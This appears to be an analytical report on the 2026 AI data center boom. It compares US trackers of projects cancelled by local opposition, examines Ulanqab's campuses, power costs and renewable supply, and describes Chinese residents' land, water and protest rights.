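| Relae | July–September | 16 | $64 billion | Stopped because of community opposition |

Data Center Watch has the broadest definition, since it includes projects that are delayed but not canceled. Its second-quarter figures, reported in TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), are much lower than its first-quarter figures. The number of opposition groups also nearly stopped growing, rising only from 833 to 843. Even so, opponents blocked or delayed more than half of the large projects the tracker began following in the second quarter.

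Heatmap Pro, the data service of the climate news site Heatmap, surveys public officials and follows regulatory filings and local news. Its total covers only projects that developers or governments have canceled. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) also reports that about half of the projects that met a local backlash in 2026 were canceled, and that about $1 trillion of investment now faces serious opposition. Heatmap considers its dollar total an undercount because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. The total also omits some projects stalled by state moratoria.

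Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, publishes a narrower count with more detail on how each project ended. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that local governments blocked 11 of the 16 projects stopped in the third quarter, seven by formal rejection and four through zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five.

Data Center Watch's and Heatmap's figures for the first half of the year are fairly consistent. Heatmap's imply about $130 billion in cancellations. Data Center Watch's two quarters add up to $198 billion, or somewhat less if a delayed project appears in both quarters. A higher total makes sense because Data Center Watch also counts delays.

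The third-quarter difference is harder to explain. Heatmap and Relae both counted stopped projects, yet Heatmap's total is twice as large. Relae's 16 projects average $4 billion each, so a few very large projects could account for the gap. The trackers may also disagree about whether opposition caused a cancellation. Fortune describes a developer that withdrew a 250 MW project in North Carolina and blamed zoning changes for delaying construction. Residents had also protested, collected signatures and spoken at public meetings. The developer has little reason to help a tracker judge how much those protests mattered.

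It is also unclear whether opponents stopped more projects as the year went on, though they were clearly stopping more than a year earlier. Heatmap's dollar total for the third quarter matched its total for the whole first half, but Data Center Watch's count fell from 75 in the first quarter to 45 in the second. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026), by Carbon Direct, which later became Relae, reported more than 20 cancellations in the first few months of the year, a record pace. Relae counted 16 in the third quarter, which was a decrease if it used the same method. Its widely reported "doubling" compares those 16 with seven in the same quarter of 2025.

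*Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) gives Relae's estimate of projects withdrawn or stalled since 2024 as $271 million. That total is almost certainly wrong, because Relae's figure for the third quarter alone is $64 billion. The intended total is probably $271 billion. The third quarter would then account for about 24% of it, which is plausible given how quickly cancellations have increased since 2024.

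### Why the dollar totals overstate lost computing

At $38 billion per gigawatt, Heatmap's $260 billion would pay for about 7 GW of IT capacity. The capacity would be higher if some of the announced sums exclude chips, as those for early proposals may. But this doesn't mean the United States has 7 GW less computing than it would have had without local opposition.

The announced value of a project is what its developer hopes to spend, often in stages over many years. Heatmap compares its total for canceled projects with the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies are expected to invest this year. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but the canceled total can't simply be subtracted from this year's spending. Some of that money was for buildings planned for much later, and some developers had no customer or power supply and might have failed without any protests.

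Most of the money would also have gone to servers and networking equipment, which a company can install elsewhere. When Google or Microsoft loses a site, it loses time and the money it spent on design, lawyers and land options.

Developers facing organized resistance "don't stop building: They relocate," says Daniel Aldrich, a political scientist at Northeastern University who studies disputes over unwanted facilities, in the university's *Economist Snapshot*. This is his judgment rather than a count of relocated projects, but it fits the earlier cases in Arizona and Virginia, where developers returned with similar or smaller plans nearby. The trackers' totals don't show how many projects found a new site, and they can count a project that moves to the next county as a full loss in the first.

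A developer that relocates may still have to wait years for a new grid connection or accept a site with worse power and fiber links. Relocating also becomes harder as more counties adopt moratoria in advance. If the delay is long enough, the chips planned for the first building may be out of date before the second one opens.

The 25 projects that Heatmap Pro counted as canceled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 GW of power, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). That is about 4% of the 106 GW that the research firm BloombergNEF forecasts American data centers will need by 2035. Several years of cancellations at the faster pace of 2026 would remove a much larger share, unless most of the projects moved elsewhere.

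Opposition is only one reason data centers open late. In February, the data firm Sightline Climate found that up to 11 GW of capacity due worldwide in 2026 showed no signs of construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Shortages of power and grid equipment were among the causes. SemiAnalysis agrees that delays are real but argues that people have exaggerated their scale. It points to the computing company CoreWeave, whose forecast of 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026 matched SemiAnalysis's own estimate, even though some of the data centers CoreWeave relies on were late. SemiAnalysis sells such estimates, so it has an interest in advertising its successes, but a large company can meet its overall target while individual sites fall behind.

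### Does China fuel the opposition?

Technology companies often argue that blocking data centers helps China in the AI race. In 2026, some of the industry's supporters also blamed China for the opposition itself. AI industry groups did so in June, according to Axios. President Trump called the opposition a "China PR thing". Experts told the fact-checking site PolitiFact in September that this was exaggerated.

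China's government would have an obvious motive. Chinese AI companies are short of the best chips, so anything that slows American construction could help them catch up. Posting about an existing local dispute is also easy, because the people running the accounts don't have to invent a grievance. But we can't infer from a motive how much they did or whether it worked.

In August, the social network X reported that of about 200,000 accounts it suspected of being Chinese, about 200 were involved in the debate over data centers. That is some evidence of Chinese participation, but it is only 0.1% of the accounts, so data centers don't seem to have been a priority for whoever ran the suspected accounts. A few accounts can reach a large audience, though. X's count doesn't show how many Americans saw the posts, and nobody has measured an effect on public opinion.

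To stop a project, an influence campaign would have to change residents' minds, and those residents would then have to persuade officials. Many residents had their own reasons to object. Speaking to local media about the North Carolina project in 2025, resident Lorraine McAvoy said "the consumers of the utility" would pay for new infrastructure. The market monitor's figures support that complaint in PJM's region. Virginia's campaigns had formed a statewide coalition by 2023, well before the surge that the industry groups were trying to explain.

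Foreign accounts could have more influence over online petitions, because people can sign them from anywhere. In the second quarter of 2026, a Change.org petition against a project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures, many times the total Data Center Watch had found on all petitions by early 2025. Most of the signers probably don't live near the site, so the total is a poor measure of local opinion. County officials can learn more from a public hearing, where speakers normally give their names and often say where they live.

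## Ulanqab in 2026: how the campuses are built and powered

Ulanqab had signed agreements for 84 data center projects by the end of 2025, according to Caixin Global, and for 109 by the end of August 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *Grassland city in N China's Inner Mongolia transforms into an AI computing hub* (2026). That is about three new projects a month, during a period when governors in New York and Texas were pausing data centers. Most of the agreed capacity has not been built, and published figures for the size of the city's best-known campus range from 120 MW to 3 GW.

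### Wind, cold and a short route to Beijing

Ulanqab used to be a poor farming city with harsh winters, little rain and a short growing season, but its cool climate suits data centers. The average temperature is 4.3°C over the year and 18.8°C in summer, so operators can cool their equipment with outdoor air for nearly ten months a year. People's Daily Online puts the energy saving at 30%, which looks too high. According to the IEA, cooling uses 7% to 30% of a data center's electricity, so even an inefficient site would have to eliminate all its cooling to save 30%. Improving from China's average PUE of 1.48 to the 1.2 limit for western China would save 19%.

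Data centers in Ulanqab pay about 0.30 to 0.35 yuan (4.4 to 5.2 US cents) per kWh for electricity. Those on the eastern coast pay 0.60 to 0.70 yuan, according to *Ulaanqab emerges as AI computing hub* (Zhang, 2026). The city has 20.67 GW of wind and solar plants and little other industry to use their output. CNA reported that it also has plenty of land, some of it potato farms. Alibaba Cloud's data center manager in the city, Wang Zhaoyang, called low power prices the most decisive factor, according to *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub Thanks to Low Energy Prices* (Chen).

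Ulanqab is about 240 kilometers from Beijing in a straight line. Few other parts of western China with cheap wind power and cold air are so close. Data takes 2.1 milliseconds to travel between the two cities, according to People's Daily Online. The local government's figure of 4.2 milliseconds, reported in Global Times' *World's largest single AI computing facility enters operation in China's Ulanqab* (2026), is evidently for the round trip. Light covers about 420 kilometers of fiber in 2.1 milliseconds, so either the cable takes a roundabout path or equipment along the way adds some delay. The connection is still easily fast enough for a chatbot, so a company can train models in Ulanqab and also serve Beijing users from there. More than 60% of Inner Mongolia's computing capacity is allocated to Beijing, according to Li and Yuan's *Inner Mongolia flexing green computing, AI biz strengths*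 (2026).

Ulanqab also started early. Huawei first visited its high-tech zone in 2013 to discuss a data center, and Apple signed an agreement in 2018, four years before the government approved the Eastern Data, Western Computing program. Inner Mongolia as a whole is one of the program's eight hubs, though some news reports call Ulanqab the hub. The planners named only Horinger as the hub's cluster, although China Daily now counts Ulanqab's parks as part of it.

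### Signed, built and running

Rack counts measure construction better than project counts do, because a single agreement can cover one hall or a gigawatt campus. The total for signed projects comes from People's Daily Online. The other two totals come from *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes, Ulanqab is emerging as a computing hub* (Zhang Yiyi, 2026), which cites local authorities. The power column assumes that Ulanqab counts a standard rack as 2.5 kilowatts, as Qingyang did.

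| Stage | Racks | Share of signed racks | Power at 2.5 kW per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | More than 7 million | 100% | 17.5 GW |
| Built | 720,000 | 10% | 1.8 GW |
| In operation | 460,000 | 7% | 1.15 GW |

In October, companies had 22 projects under construction in the high-tech zone, with nearly 30,000 workers on site.

Electricity use can be used to check the last row. Computing in Ulanqab used 4.3 billion kWh in 2025 and should use about 9 billion in 2026, according to a Xinhua report carried by Global Times. Data centers used 4 billion of that in the first half, so they would use 5 billion in the second half, an average of 1.13 GW. If the forecast holds, most of the racks must be in real use, because that average is close to the racks' 1.15 GW, even though it includes cooling. Of the built racks, 64% are in operation, which is above the government's 60% target. The clusters in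 Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei all missed that target in 2025. However, "in operation" could include some racks that no customer has rented.

The rest of the region is at a similar stage. Projects already running account for 7.46% of the 731.1 billion yuan that Inner Mongolia plans to invest in computing, according to Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026).

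Ulanqab's 109 agreements are worth more than 700 billion yuan (about $104 billion) in total. Spread over 17.5 GW, that is $5.9 billion per gigawatt, less than a sixth of Epoch AI's per-gigawatt estimate for a data center filled with chips. The agreements therefore seem to cover mostly buildings and power equipment, and the chips still have to be obtained. Even a large agreement also commits a company to little at first. For example, the operator GDS has signed a cooperation agreement to invest more than 30 billion yuan over five years in gigawatt-scale clusters in the city, according to BTW Media.

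DeepSeek has most likely started construction in Ulanqab, but nobody has reported how much of the project is under way. In August, Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the company planned to add 1 GW of computing there. Global Times also found a DeepSeek job posting in Ulanqab for a senior data center engineer. A month later, a Bloomberg story in The Star named DeepSeek among the companies building giant data centers in the area. An AI-generated summary on Caixin Global's site lists DeepSeek with firms that have already built there, which is probably a mistake.

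### How big is the Galaxy Campus?

Envision, a Chinese maker of wind turbines and batteries, opened its Galaxy Campus in Ulanqab on 6 August 2026. Some Chinese media called it the country's answer to Stargate. News stories report at least four different sizes for the campus, mainly because they mix up what Envision has built with what it plans to build.

| Size | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
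| 120 MW | The first phase | Delivered in August 2026, with work continuing in late October |
| 800 MW | IT capacity of all four phases | Planned for the end of 2027 |
| 2 GW | The campus's eventual capacity, or the wind and solar plants behind it | Planned |
| 3 GW | All of Envision's data centers in Inner Mongolia | Planned |

Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues toured the site in September for SemiAnalysis, and the first two figures come from their report, *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Enerdata's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI data centre in Inner Mongolia (China)* also gives 120 MW for the first phase and adds that two Chinese technology companies have taken all of that capacity.

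Envision's announcement (2026) describes a campus "designed to scale to over 2GW of capacity", without saying what kind of capacity. But an Envision spokesperson told Lu (2026), in *Envision Turns Wind Power Into AI Power in Northern China*, that 2 GW of renewable energy capacity backs the data center. The spokesperson's account closely fits the 800 MW plan. A local planning official expects 10 GW of new wind and solar plants around the high-tech zone to generate more than 30 billion kWh a year. At that rate, 2 GW would generate about 6 billion kWh. An 800 MW campus running at 70% of capacity, with 20% extra for cooling and other overheads, would use 5.9 billion kWh. This match doesn't prove what Envision meant, but 800 MW is the safer figure for the planned campus because it comes with a completion date and tenants.

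Even the first 120 MW may not be fully running. EconoTimes' *Envision Activates 800 V DC System for AI Workloads in China* (2026) cites a Caixin report that a contractor was still building and commissioning parts of the first phase on 24 October. Envision has not disclosed how much power the campus uses or how many chips it has connected.

### Could it hold a million GPUs?

In its announcement, Envision says the building can support up to one million AI chips and deliver one million petaflops at "full build-out", but several news stories gave both figures for the center as it opened in August. (Zhang's article in China Daily gives "one million FLOPS", which is too low by a factor of a quadrillion.) Envision can't have been running one million petaflops then, because all the computing capacity operating in Ulanqab at the end of that month totaled 190,000 petaflops.

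The 120 MW power supply is also too small for a million chips. It would provide 120 watts per chip, while an H100 can draw up to 700 watts, not counting its server and network equipment.

We can make a better estimate from sites where Epoch AI has estimated both power and computing capacity. It estimates that VNET's Ulanqab campus has 123,000 H100-equivalents on 221 MW, or 557 per megawatt. At that ratio, Galaxy's 120 MW would support about 67,000. For Huawei's site near Hohhot, Epoch AI estimates 81,000 on 170 MW, and at that ratio Galaxy would support about 57,000. For another site in the directory, it estimates only 32,000 on 169 MW, and at that ratio Galaxy would support about 23,000. The actual number depends on the chips, which Envision hasn't named, according to The Next Web.

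These figures are in H100-equivalents, which measure peak speed, so a hall can contain many more physical chips than its figure if the chips are slow, or far fewer if they are fast. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that 312 MW could run 520 of Huawei's CM384 systems, which have 384 chips each, or 2,154 of Nvidia's GB200 racks, which have 72. At the same ratio, a 120 MW building could run at most 77,000 Huawei chips or 60,000 Nvidia ones. Each of those Nvidia chips counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the Nvidia building would have about 150,000 H100-equivalents.

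A million Huawei chips would need about 1.6 GW for the AI systems alone. Envision's number is therefore plausible for a 2 GW data center, but the 800 MW campus it expects to finish in 2027 could power only about half a million.

### Construction and equipment

Tan and colleagues report that Envision delivered the first phase within a year and for a fifth of the American cost. Some charts in the article credit Envision as a source, so the cost comparison may rest partly on Envision's own numbers. SemiAnalysis also sells data on Chinese data centers.

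It probably leaves out the chips as well, because Envision is building all four phases to suit two internet companies, which would normally install their own servers. In an American AI data center, everything except servers and networking makes up about a third of the cost. If that portion cost a fifth as much and the chips cost the same, the total would fall by about 27%.

Part of the saving comes from Envision's main business. The company makes its own wind turbines and has a blade factory across the road from the campus. It also made the batteries, designed the low-voltage power modules and helped design the prefabricated substation. Labor is plentiful too. Tan and colleagues add that such projects earn thin returns, and that Envision benefits mainly because its data centers create demand for the power and equipment it already sells. An American developer that needed a normal profit on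 the building itself couldn't match that part of the saving.

Galaxy's cooling system is simpler than those at most American sites. Liquid-cooled and air-cooled servers share one water loop, and there is no central chiller, the large refrigeration machine that cools water below the outdoor temperature. American operators usually keep a chiller for their air-cooled equipment. Nvidia says its Vera Rubin systems can run on water at 45°C, and outdoor air in Ulanqab can easily cool water to that temperature. Other data centers in northern China have used the same design for years, so it isn't a great risk for Envision.

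The electrical system is more experimental. Grids deliver alternating current, but chips use direct current. A conventional data center converts power several times on the way to the chip, and each conversion needs equipment and wastes some energy as heat. In one 5 MW hall at Galaxy, solid-state transformers convert 10,000-volt alternating current directly into 800-volt direct current for the racks. This removes several intermediate steps, including the usual uninterruptible power supply. Envision expects the design to save copper and money but has published no measured results. The hall accounts for only about 4% of the first phase.

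### Building speed from satellite pictures

Developers advertise short construction times. Alibaba Cloud's Wang told Chen that modular construction had cut the time needed to build an AI data center to 100 days, from the usual six to 12 months. Caixin Global puts construction time at six to 12 months in China, 12 to 24 months in the United States and up to 30 months in Europe.

Epoch AI's satellite images of the VNET campus suggest a slower pace. Workers began clearing land in late March 2024. In February 2025, five buildings were under construction, and none had a complete roof. Epoch AI estimates that the first building started operating in July 2025, about 15 months after clearing began. Two more followed in November and a fourth in December, bringing the campus to 221 MW in 20 months. The western group of buildings is taking about two years. Workers cleared the land for it in late 2024,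 and the buildings were still incomplete in mid-2026.

The opening dates are partly assumed, because Epoch AI adds three months for installing equipment after a building looks finished from above. A faster crew might have opened each building a few weeks earlier, but that can't explain Xinhua's report that VNET's first phase had been running since October 2024. None of the five buildings had a complete roof even four months after that date. VNET may have been counting an older building elsewhere in the city.

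VNET's buildings took about as long as American ones by Caixin Global's figures, if both are counted from land clearing. The campus still grew quickly, by about 11 MW a month, because VNET worked on many buildings at once. That is close to Galaxy's pace of 120 MW in under a year. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) gives a similar pace, 100 MW in 12 months, as typical for China.

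To reach 800 MW by the end of 2027, Envision would have to add about 40 MW a month, roughly four times as fast as either campus has grown so far. It has already started on the rest of the site, so this isn't impossible, but a delay into 2028 wouldn't be surprising.

### Green direct connection and the 2026 energy plan

A data center normally buys electricity from the public grid, which mixes the output of every plant connected to it. Under a green direct connection, a wind or solar plant supplies a particular user over a dedicated line. The user can keep its grid connection for times when the plant produces too little.

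The operator Centrin Data has one of the first such projects for a data center in China. A 16-kilometer line connects its Ulanqab site to 300 MW of wind and solar plants with 45 MW of battery storage. Centrin expects to use 848 million kWh a year from them, an average of 97 MW, so it needed about three megawatts of capacity for each megawatt of average supply. A company representative told Zhang Yiyi that the direct line reduces transmission losses and significantly cuts electricity costs. Envision is building its own wind farms and a dedicated line for Galaxy. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* contrasts this with American developers, who have turned to gas turbines when the grid couldn't supply them soon enough.

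China's central government now wants more of these connections. The energy plan for 2026 to 2030, released in late June 2026, repeatedly mentions green direct connection, a term the previous plan never used. According to Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, the previous plan listed data centers as a type of new infrastructure to build efficiently, while the new one uses the term "computing power" and treats it as a source of electricity demand that planners should place and connect along with the power plants.

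The reason is the curtailment of surplus wind and solar power in northern and western China. Planners could build more long-distance lines to carry that power east, but they could also move electricity users west. Computing is unusually easy to move because its results travel over fiber. Ma finds that the biggest data center clusters are in the regions with the highest curtailment.

Ma also sees a trade motive. China exported a record 68 GW of solar panels in March 2026, and its growing exports of clean energy equipment have angered other advanced economies. New data centers would give manufacturers customers at home. Ma infers this motive from the plan's wording and the data centers' locations, but companies might have chosen those locations anyway, because places with a lot of surplus wind also have cheap power and empty land.

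### When the wind drops

Data centers are poorly suited to using surplus power because they run all the time. A 100 MW site can use power that might otherwise be wasted in a windy hour, but it still needs 100 MW when the wind drops. Inner Mongolia is one of China's main coal regions, so much of the power in calm hours is likely to come from coal plants.

When the wind drops, continuing to train is cheaper than pausing until it returns. At Epoch AI's standard cost, a 100 MW site has about $2.5 billion worth of servers and networking equipment. If this equipment lasts five years, it costs the owner about $58,000 an hour whether or not it runs. Electricity at Ulanqab's price costs $5,200 an hour, and it would still cost less than the equipment if the price rose tenfold during a calm spell.

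Batteries cover only short gaps in power. Galaxy's batteries provide minutes of backup, according to EconoTimes, and mainly smooth sudden changes in the chips' demand. Ulanqab's storage facilities could store up to 11.1 million kWh in total, Lu reports. If they were full and served no one else, they could run the city's data centers for about ten hours at the load expected in late 2026. During a calm of several days, the data centers would depend on other power plants.

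In Chifeng, another city in Inner Mongolia, Envision built a 2 GW off-grid system of wind, solar and storage to supply an ammonia plant. The system also powers a small pilot data center. Galaxy, by contrast, takes power from both the grid and Envision's wind farms.

These limits matter for the hub regions' 80% renewable electricity rule. A 100 MW site running constantly uses 876 million kWh a year, so it needs 701 million from renewables. Even if its own wind farm supplies all of that, the site can still use coal power for the other 175 million kWh, which equals 73 days of its electricity use.

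If a data center buys certificates instead, the money may support a wind or solar plant, but the data center can still run on the ordinary grid mix all year. Meeting the 80% target is much stronger evidence of clean power at a site with a direct connection. Alibaba says green power supplies 90% of its Ulanqab data center, and UCloud, a Shanghai cloud company, puts its share at around 80%. Both figures would be more informative if the companies said how much they cover with certificates.

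Zhang reports that green power makes up about 67% of Ulanqab's electricity supply, while Lu reports that renewables made up two thirds of its installed generating capacity. Wind and solar plants produce less electricity per megawatt than a coal plant that runs steadily, so renewables' share of the electricity is probably lower than two thirds. For example, if they ran for the equivalent of 3,000 hours a year at full power and the other plants for 4,500, renewables would supply 57%.

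The city's wind and solar plants also could not power every signed project. At the equivalent of 3,000 hours of full output a year, the existing 20.67 GW would generate about 62 billion kWh, and the 10 GW that officials hope to add near the high-tech zone would bring that to 92 billion. All 7 million signed racks, running at 70% of capacity, would use 107 billion kWh, not counting cooling. The official who described the 10 GW said it would cover future growth in demand, which would be true only if companies build a fraction of what they have signed.

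### What cheap power is worth

At 0.35 yuan per kWh, a constant 100 MW load in Ulanqab costs 307 million yuan, or about $46 million, a year. At 9 cents per kWh, roughly the recent average for American industrial customers, the same load would cost $79 million. The difference of $33 million a year is less than 1% of the $3.8 billion it costs to build and equip a site with 100 MW of IT capacity.

Electricity in eastern China costs 0.60 to 0.70 yuan (8.9 to 10.4 cents) per kilowatt-hour, about as much as American industrial customers pay or somewhat more. The saving from building in Ulanqab is largest for a Chinese company that would otherwise build on the coast.

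Wang told Chen that data centers in Ulanqab can save 5 billion yuan a year on electricity compared with data centers of the same size in other cities. A company saves 0.25 to 0.40 yuan per kWh, depending on which reported prices we compare. To save 5 billion yuan, it would have to use 12.5 billion to 20 billion kWh a year, a constant load of 1.4 to 2.3 GW. All the data centers in Ulanqab together should use only about 9 billion kWh in 2026. Alibaba operates nearly half of them, so Wang can't have been describing what it saves now.

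Caixin Global gives the same 5 billion yuan saving for a 1 GW data center that uses 8.8 billion kWh a year. That would require a price difference of 0.57 yuan per kWh, with power in the other city costing around 0.90 yuan. At the reported eastern prices, a 1 GW center would save 2.2 billion to 3.5 billion yuan ($330 million to $520 million). Zhang's estimate for a 2 GW campus, which would use 17.5 billion kWh a year and save 5.25 billion to 7 billion yuan, is more consistent with those prices. Wang may have had a campus of about that size in mind.

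Less efficient chips offset part of Ulanqab's electricity price advantage over the United States. VNET's campus needs about 1.8 kilowatts of IT power for each H100-equivalent, while Google's in Omaha needs 1.2. At full load, ignoring cooling, VNET would pay about $820 a year in electricity per H100-equivalent at Ulanqab's price, and Google would pay about $940 at the American average. If Epoch AI's projections for Omaha are right, newer chips will have cut Google's cost to about $340 by late 2028.

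## What residents of Chinese data center towns gain, lose and can say

Local people have made money feeding and housing the nearly 30,000 construction workers in Ulanqab's high-tech zone. A woman surnamed Yin, whose family runs a food stall beside the building sites, told Bloomberg that hundreds of workers came every day. "How can this not be good?" she asked in the story, which The Star carried.

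In Basumu, a village near the zone, Luo Dongmei and her husband used to take in 500 yuan (about $74) at their diner on a good day. They now take in more than 2,000 and have opened an inn, according to Beijing Review's *How a remote steppe in Inner Mongolia became the beating heart* (2026). People have turned derelict farmhouses into lodgings, where a 20-square-meter room rents for 1,600 yuan a month. A local official, Du Xile, said the township had four places to eat before 2023 and has 35 now. Beijing Review is a state magazine with reason to pick positive examples, but foreign reporters heard similar accounts.

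When AFP visited the Gui'an New Area in Guizhou in July 2026, shopkeeper Shu Peihua said the place used to be a barren mountain and that trade had picked up. Li Xixiu, another resident, credited the data centers with the main road and said villagers who once left to find work now had jobs nearby, according to the AFP story in The Star. The provincial government's website, eGuizhou (2026), reports that Gui'an gained 22,300 permanent residents in 2025 but does not report how many came because of data centers.

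Much of this income depends on construction. At Virginia's ratio of about 30 builders to each permanent worker, Ulanqab would have only about 1,000 permanent jobs once its 30,000 builders left, too few workers to fill 35 restaurants. That decline could be many years away, since companies have yet to build most of the projects they have signed for.

The permanent jobs pay well but mostly suit graduates, and a herder in late middle age is unlikely to get one. DeepSeek has offered 15,000 to 30,000 yuan a month for a senior engineer in Ulanqab. Nearly ten years ago Zhao Lin, a new graduate who had hoped to work in Shanghai, applied to a data center that UCloud was building in Ulanqab, her hometown, according to Zhang Yiyi in Global Times.

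Shu, Yin and Luo all sell things to other people in the area. A reporter who stops near a building site at lunchtime is bound to meet people like them, but won't meet a family that lost its fields and moved away.

### Land and water

*From potato farms to data centres*, a CNA video report (Lee, 2026), describes data centers replacing farms and grazing land in Ulanqab, and concern about local livelihoods. In September, BBC Mundo's *Cómo China está transformando una zona rural donde se cultivan papas* described farmers still harvesting potatoes next to the new buildings.

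In Xinhua's *From potato capital to token city* (2026), Zhou Yiguang, who manages resource development at VNET's Ulanqab base, remembers the area as "relatively desolate" in 2022. Such land may still be someone's pasture, but the data centers take up little of it. VNET plans 1.3 GW of IT capacity on 73 hectares. At that density, all 7 million racks signed for in Ulanqab would fit on about 1,000 hectares, not counting roads, substations and power plants. Wind farms cover a far larger area, although The Next Web notes that livestock graze beside the turbines. The land taken for data centers is therefore a heavy loss for a few villages but hardly affects the rest of the city.

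The clearest case of displacement is in Ningxia. The city of Zhongwei relocated wolfberry and watermelon farmers to make way for a data center park, Groenewegen-Lau reports in *Oceans of data lift all boats*, an analysis for the German think tank MERICS. Zhongwei's data centers were two-thirds idle in 2021, and most of its racks were still unused in 2025.

CNA reported doubts about Ulanqab's water supply, and a shortage could affect more people there than the loss of land. The city's data centers will probably use 9 billion kWh in 2026. If they got rid of all their heat by evaporating water, they would use at most 13.5 million cubic meters a year. If a potato field needs 250 millimeters of irrigation a season, that much water would irrigate 5,400 hectares, a few percent of the land needed to grow the city's 4.5 million tons of potatoes at typical yields.

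Actual use is probably much lower. If operators evaporated water only in the two months when outdoor air isn't cold enough to cool the servers, the total would be about 2.3 million cubic meters. If companies built everything they have signed for, both figures would grow about twelvefold, and the upper one would equal the water used to irrigate some 64,000 hectares. Farmers therefore have more reason to worry about the planned data centers than about the existing ones. The effect on farmers would depend largely on the cooling design and on whether the water comes from wells that farms also use or from treated wastewater.

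### How farmland becomes a building site

Nobody in China owns land privately. The state owns urban land, and village collectives own most farmland, which they contract to households for decades at a time. Grassland can belong to the state or to a collective, and herders hold it under similar contracts.

Under China's Land Administration Law, as revised in 2019, a collective can't sell a field to a data center company. Normally the local government expropriates the field, which makes it state land, and then sells the company the right to use it for up to 50 years. The law allows expropriation only in the public interest, which it defines to include large-scale development inside a town's planned urban area, if the province approves. An industrial park can qualify, so officials don't have to show that a private data center serves the public.

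Officials first survey the land and assess the risk of social unrest. They then post the boundaries, the purpose and the proposed compensation in the village for at least 30 days. If most members of the collective think the compensation plan is unlawful, the government must hold a hearing. It then signs agreements with the people affected, but it can still apply for approval if a few households refuse. The province approves most expropriations. China's cabinet, the State Council, must approve any that involve specially protected farmland, more than 35 hectares of other cropland, or more than 70 hectares of other land. VNET's 73 hectares would have exceeded those limits if officials had taken the land from villages all at once.

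Each province sets compensation rates for farmland by district and must update them at least every three years. The government must pay separately for houses and crops and arrange social insurance for farmers who lose their land. The old law capped payments at 30 times the land's average annual output. The revised law removed that cap and requires that farmers' standard of living not fall. Still, the rate doesn't have to match what the data center company pays for the land.

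A Chinese farmer can't refuse an expropriation the way an American landowner can refuse a developer's offer. Any hearing covers compensation, not whether the village wants a data center. Since 2020, the law has also let collectives lease land already zoned for industry directly to companies. Villagers have more power over these leases, because two thirds of the villagers or their representatives must agree.

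Officials may clear land for an industrial park years before anyone knows which companies will build there. A farmer who feels cheated then disputes the compensation with the county, so a researcher looking for opposition to data centers could easily miss the case.

### What happens to people who complain

People who object to an expropriation can ask a higher authority to review it, or sue. They can also petition, which means taking a grievance in writing or in person to a government office, sometimes a national one in Beijing. Higher offices often send petitions back to the local government the petitioner is accusing.

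Disputes over grazing land show how risky protest can be in Inner Mongolia. In 2013, authorities expelled 17 petitioners from Beijing to stop them from protesting over a land dispute, according to The Diplomat (2013). In January 2015, herders went to Beijing to protest against a military training base on their pastures. Police questioned Davshilt, one of the organizers. A friend said the authorities had also barred Davshilt from traveling to Beijing and blocked Davshilt's access to social media, according to the Southern Mongolian Human Rights Information Center (SMHRIC, 2015), a campaign group based in New York. Later that year, police detained at least 17 people after protests over some 4,000 hectares that herders had lost to a forestry company, according to Radio Free Asia's *Chinese police detain 17 ethnic Mongolians as grasslands protests spread* (2015).

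In February 2016, herders in Urad Middle Banner, a county-level district, accused hundreds of officials of illegally occupying their collective land, SMHRIC (2016) reported. Saishingaa, a herder there, had gone to court to recover 980 acres of grazing land, alleging that local officials had forged a document. Police detained Saishingaa for 15 days for "resisting arrest and providing information to foreign news media and organizations", according to *China detains dozens of ethnic Mongolians amid ongoing grassland protest*.

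These disputes are about a decade old, none involved a data center, and most of the accounts come from one campaign group. But they suggest what a farmer in Ulanqab might reasonably fear when a foreign camera crew arrives. Officials can also prevent interviews. In Baotou, another city in Inner Mongolia, they physically blocked a reporter from speaking to people near villages demolished after years of pollution, according to The Guardian's *The world wants China’s rare earth elements*.

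Interviews under these conditions are still useful for facts that the speaker can see and others can check, such as a new road or the number of restaurants, but they are a poor guide to how many people approve. AFP notes in its story that China tightly controls dissent, especially about central government policy, so residents who dislike the data centers may praise them anyway or decline to talk. Praise is therefore weak evidence of what residents think, and criticism is stronger evidence because voicing it is risky. The same caution applies to the farmers CBS News interviewed and to AFP's shopkeeper.

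### Guizhou's growth, wages and debt

Economic statistics don't depend on what residents dare to tell reporters. Guizhou has had large data centers longer than most of western China. Its economy grew by an average of 7.4% a year over the past decade, doubling in size, but its wage growth was the second lowest in the country. Cartus Bo-Xiang You and Angela Glowacki of DSET, a Taiwan-based research institute, told AFP that data centers bring heavy investment in land and equipment but have a limited effect on local incomes.

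That explanation makes sense, because money spent on servers counts as investment in the province even though most of it goes to manufacturers elsewhere, but the statistics can't confirm it. Guizhou has nearly 39 million people, and Gui'an says it has trained and placed 5,000 big-data specialists, or one for every 7,700 residents. Even if they all earned excellent salaries, the provincial average would barely move. Wages might also have grown more slowly without the data centers. China's standard wage statistics cover employees of urban organizations, so they would miss shopkeepers and food vendors, who seem to be among the main winners.

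Guizhou also has one of China's heaviest debt burdens. In 2024, with provinces ranked from least to most indebted, it came 30th for debt relative to revenue and 27th relative to GDP. Local governments borrowed to attract data centers but also to build expressways, bridges and housing, and the rankings don't separate the debt by purpose. Whatever the money was borrowed for, higher interest payments leave governments with less to spend on residents' schools and clinics.

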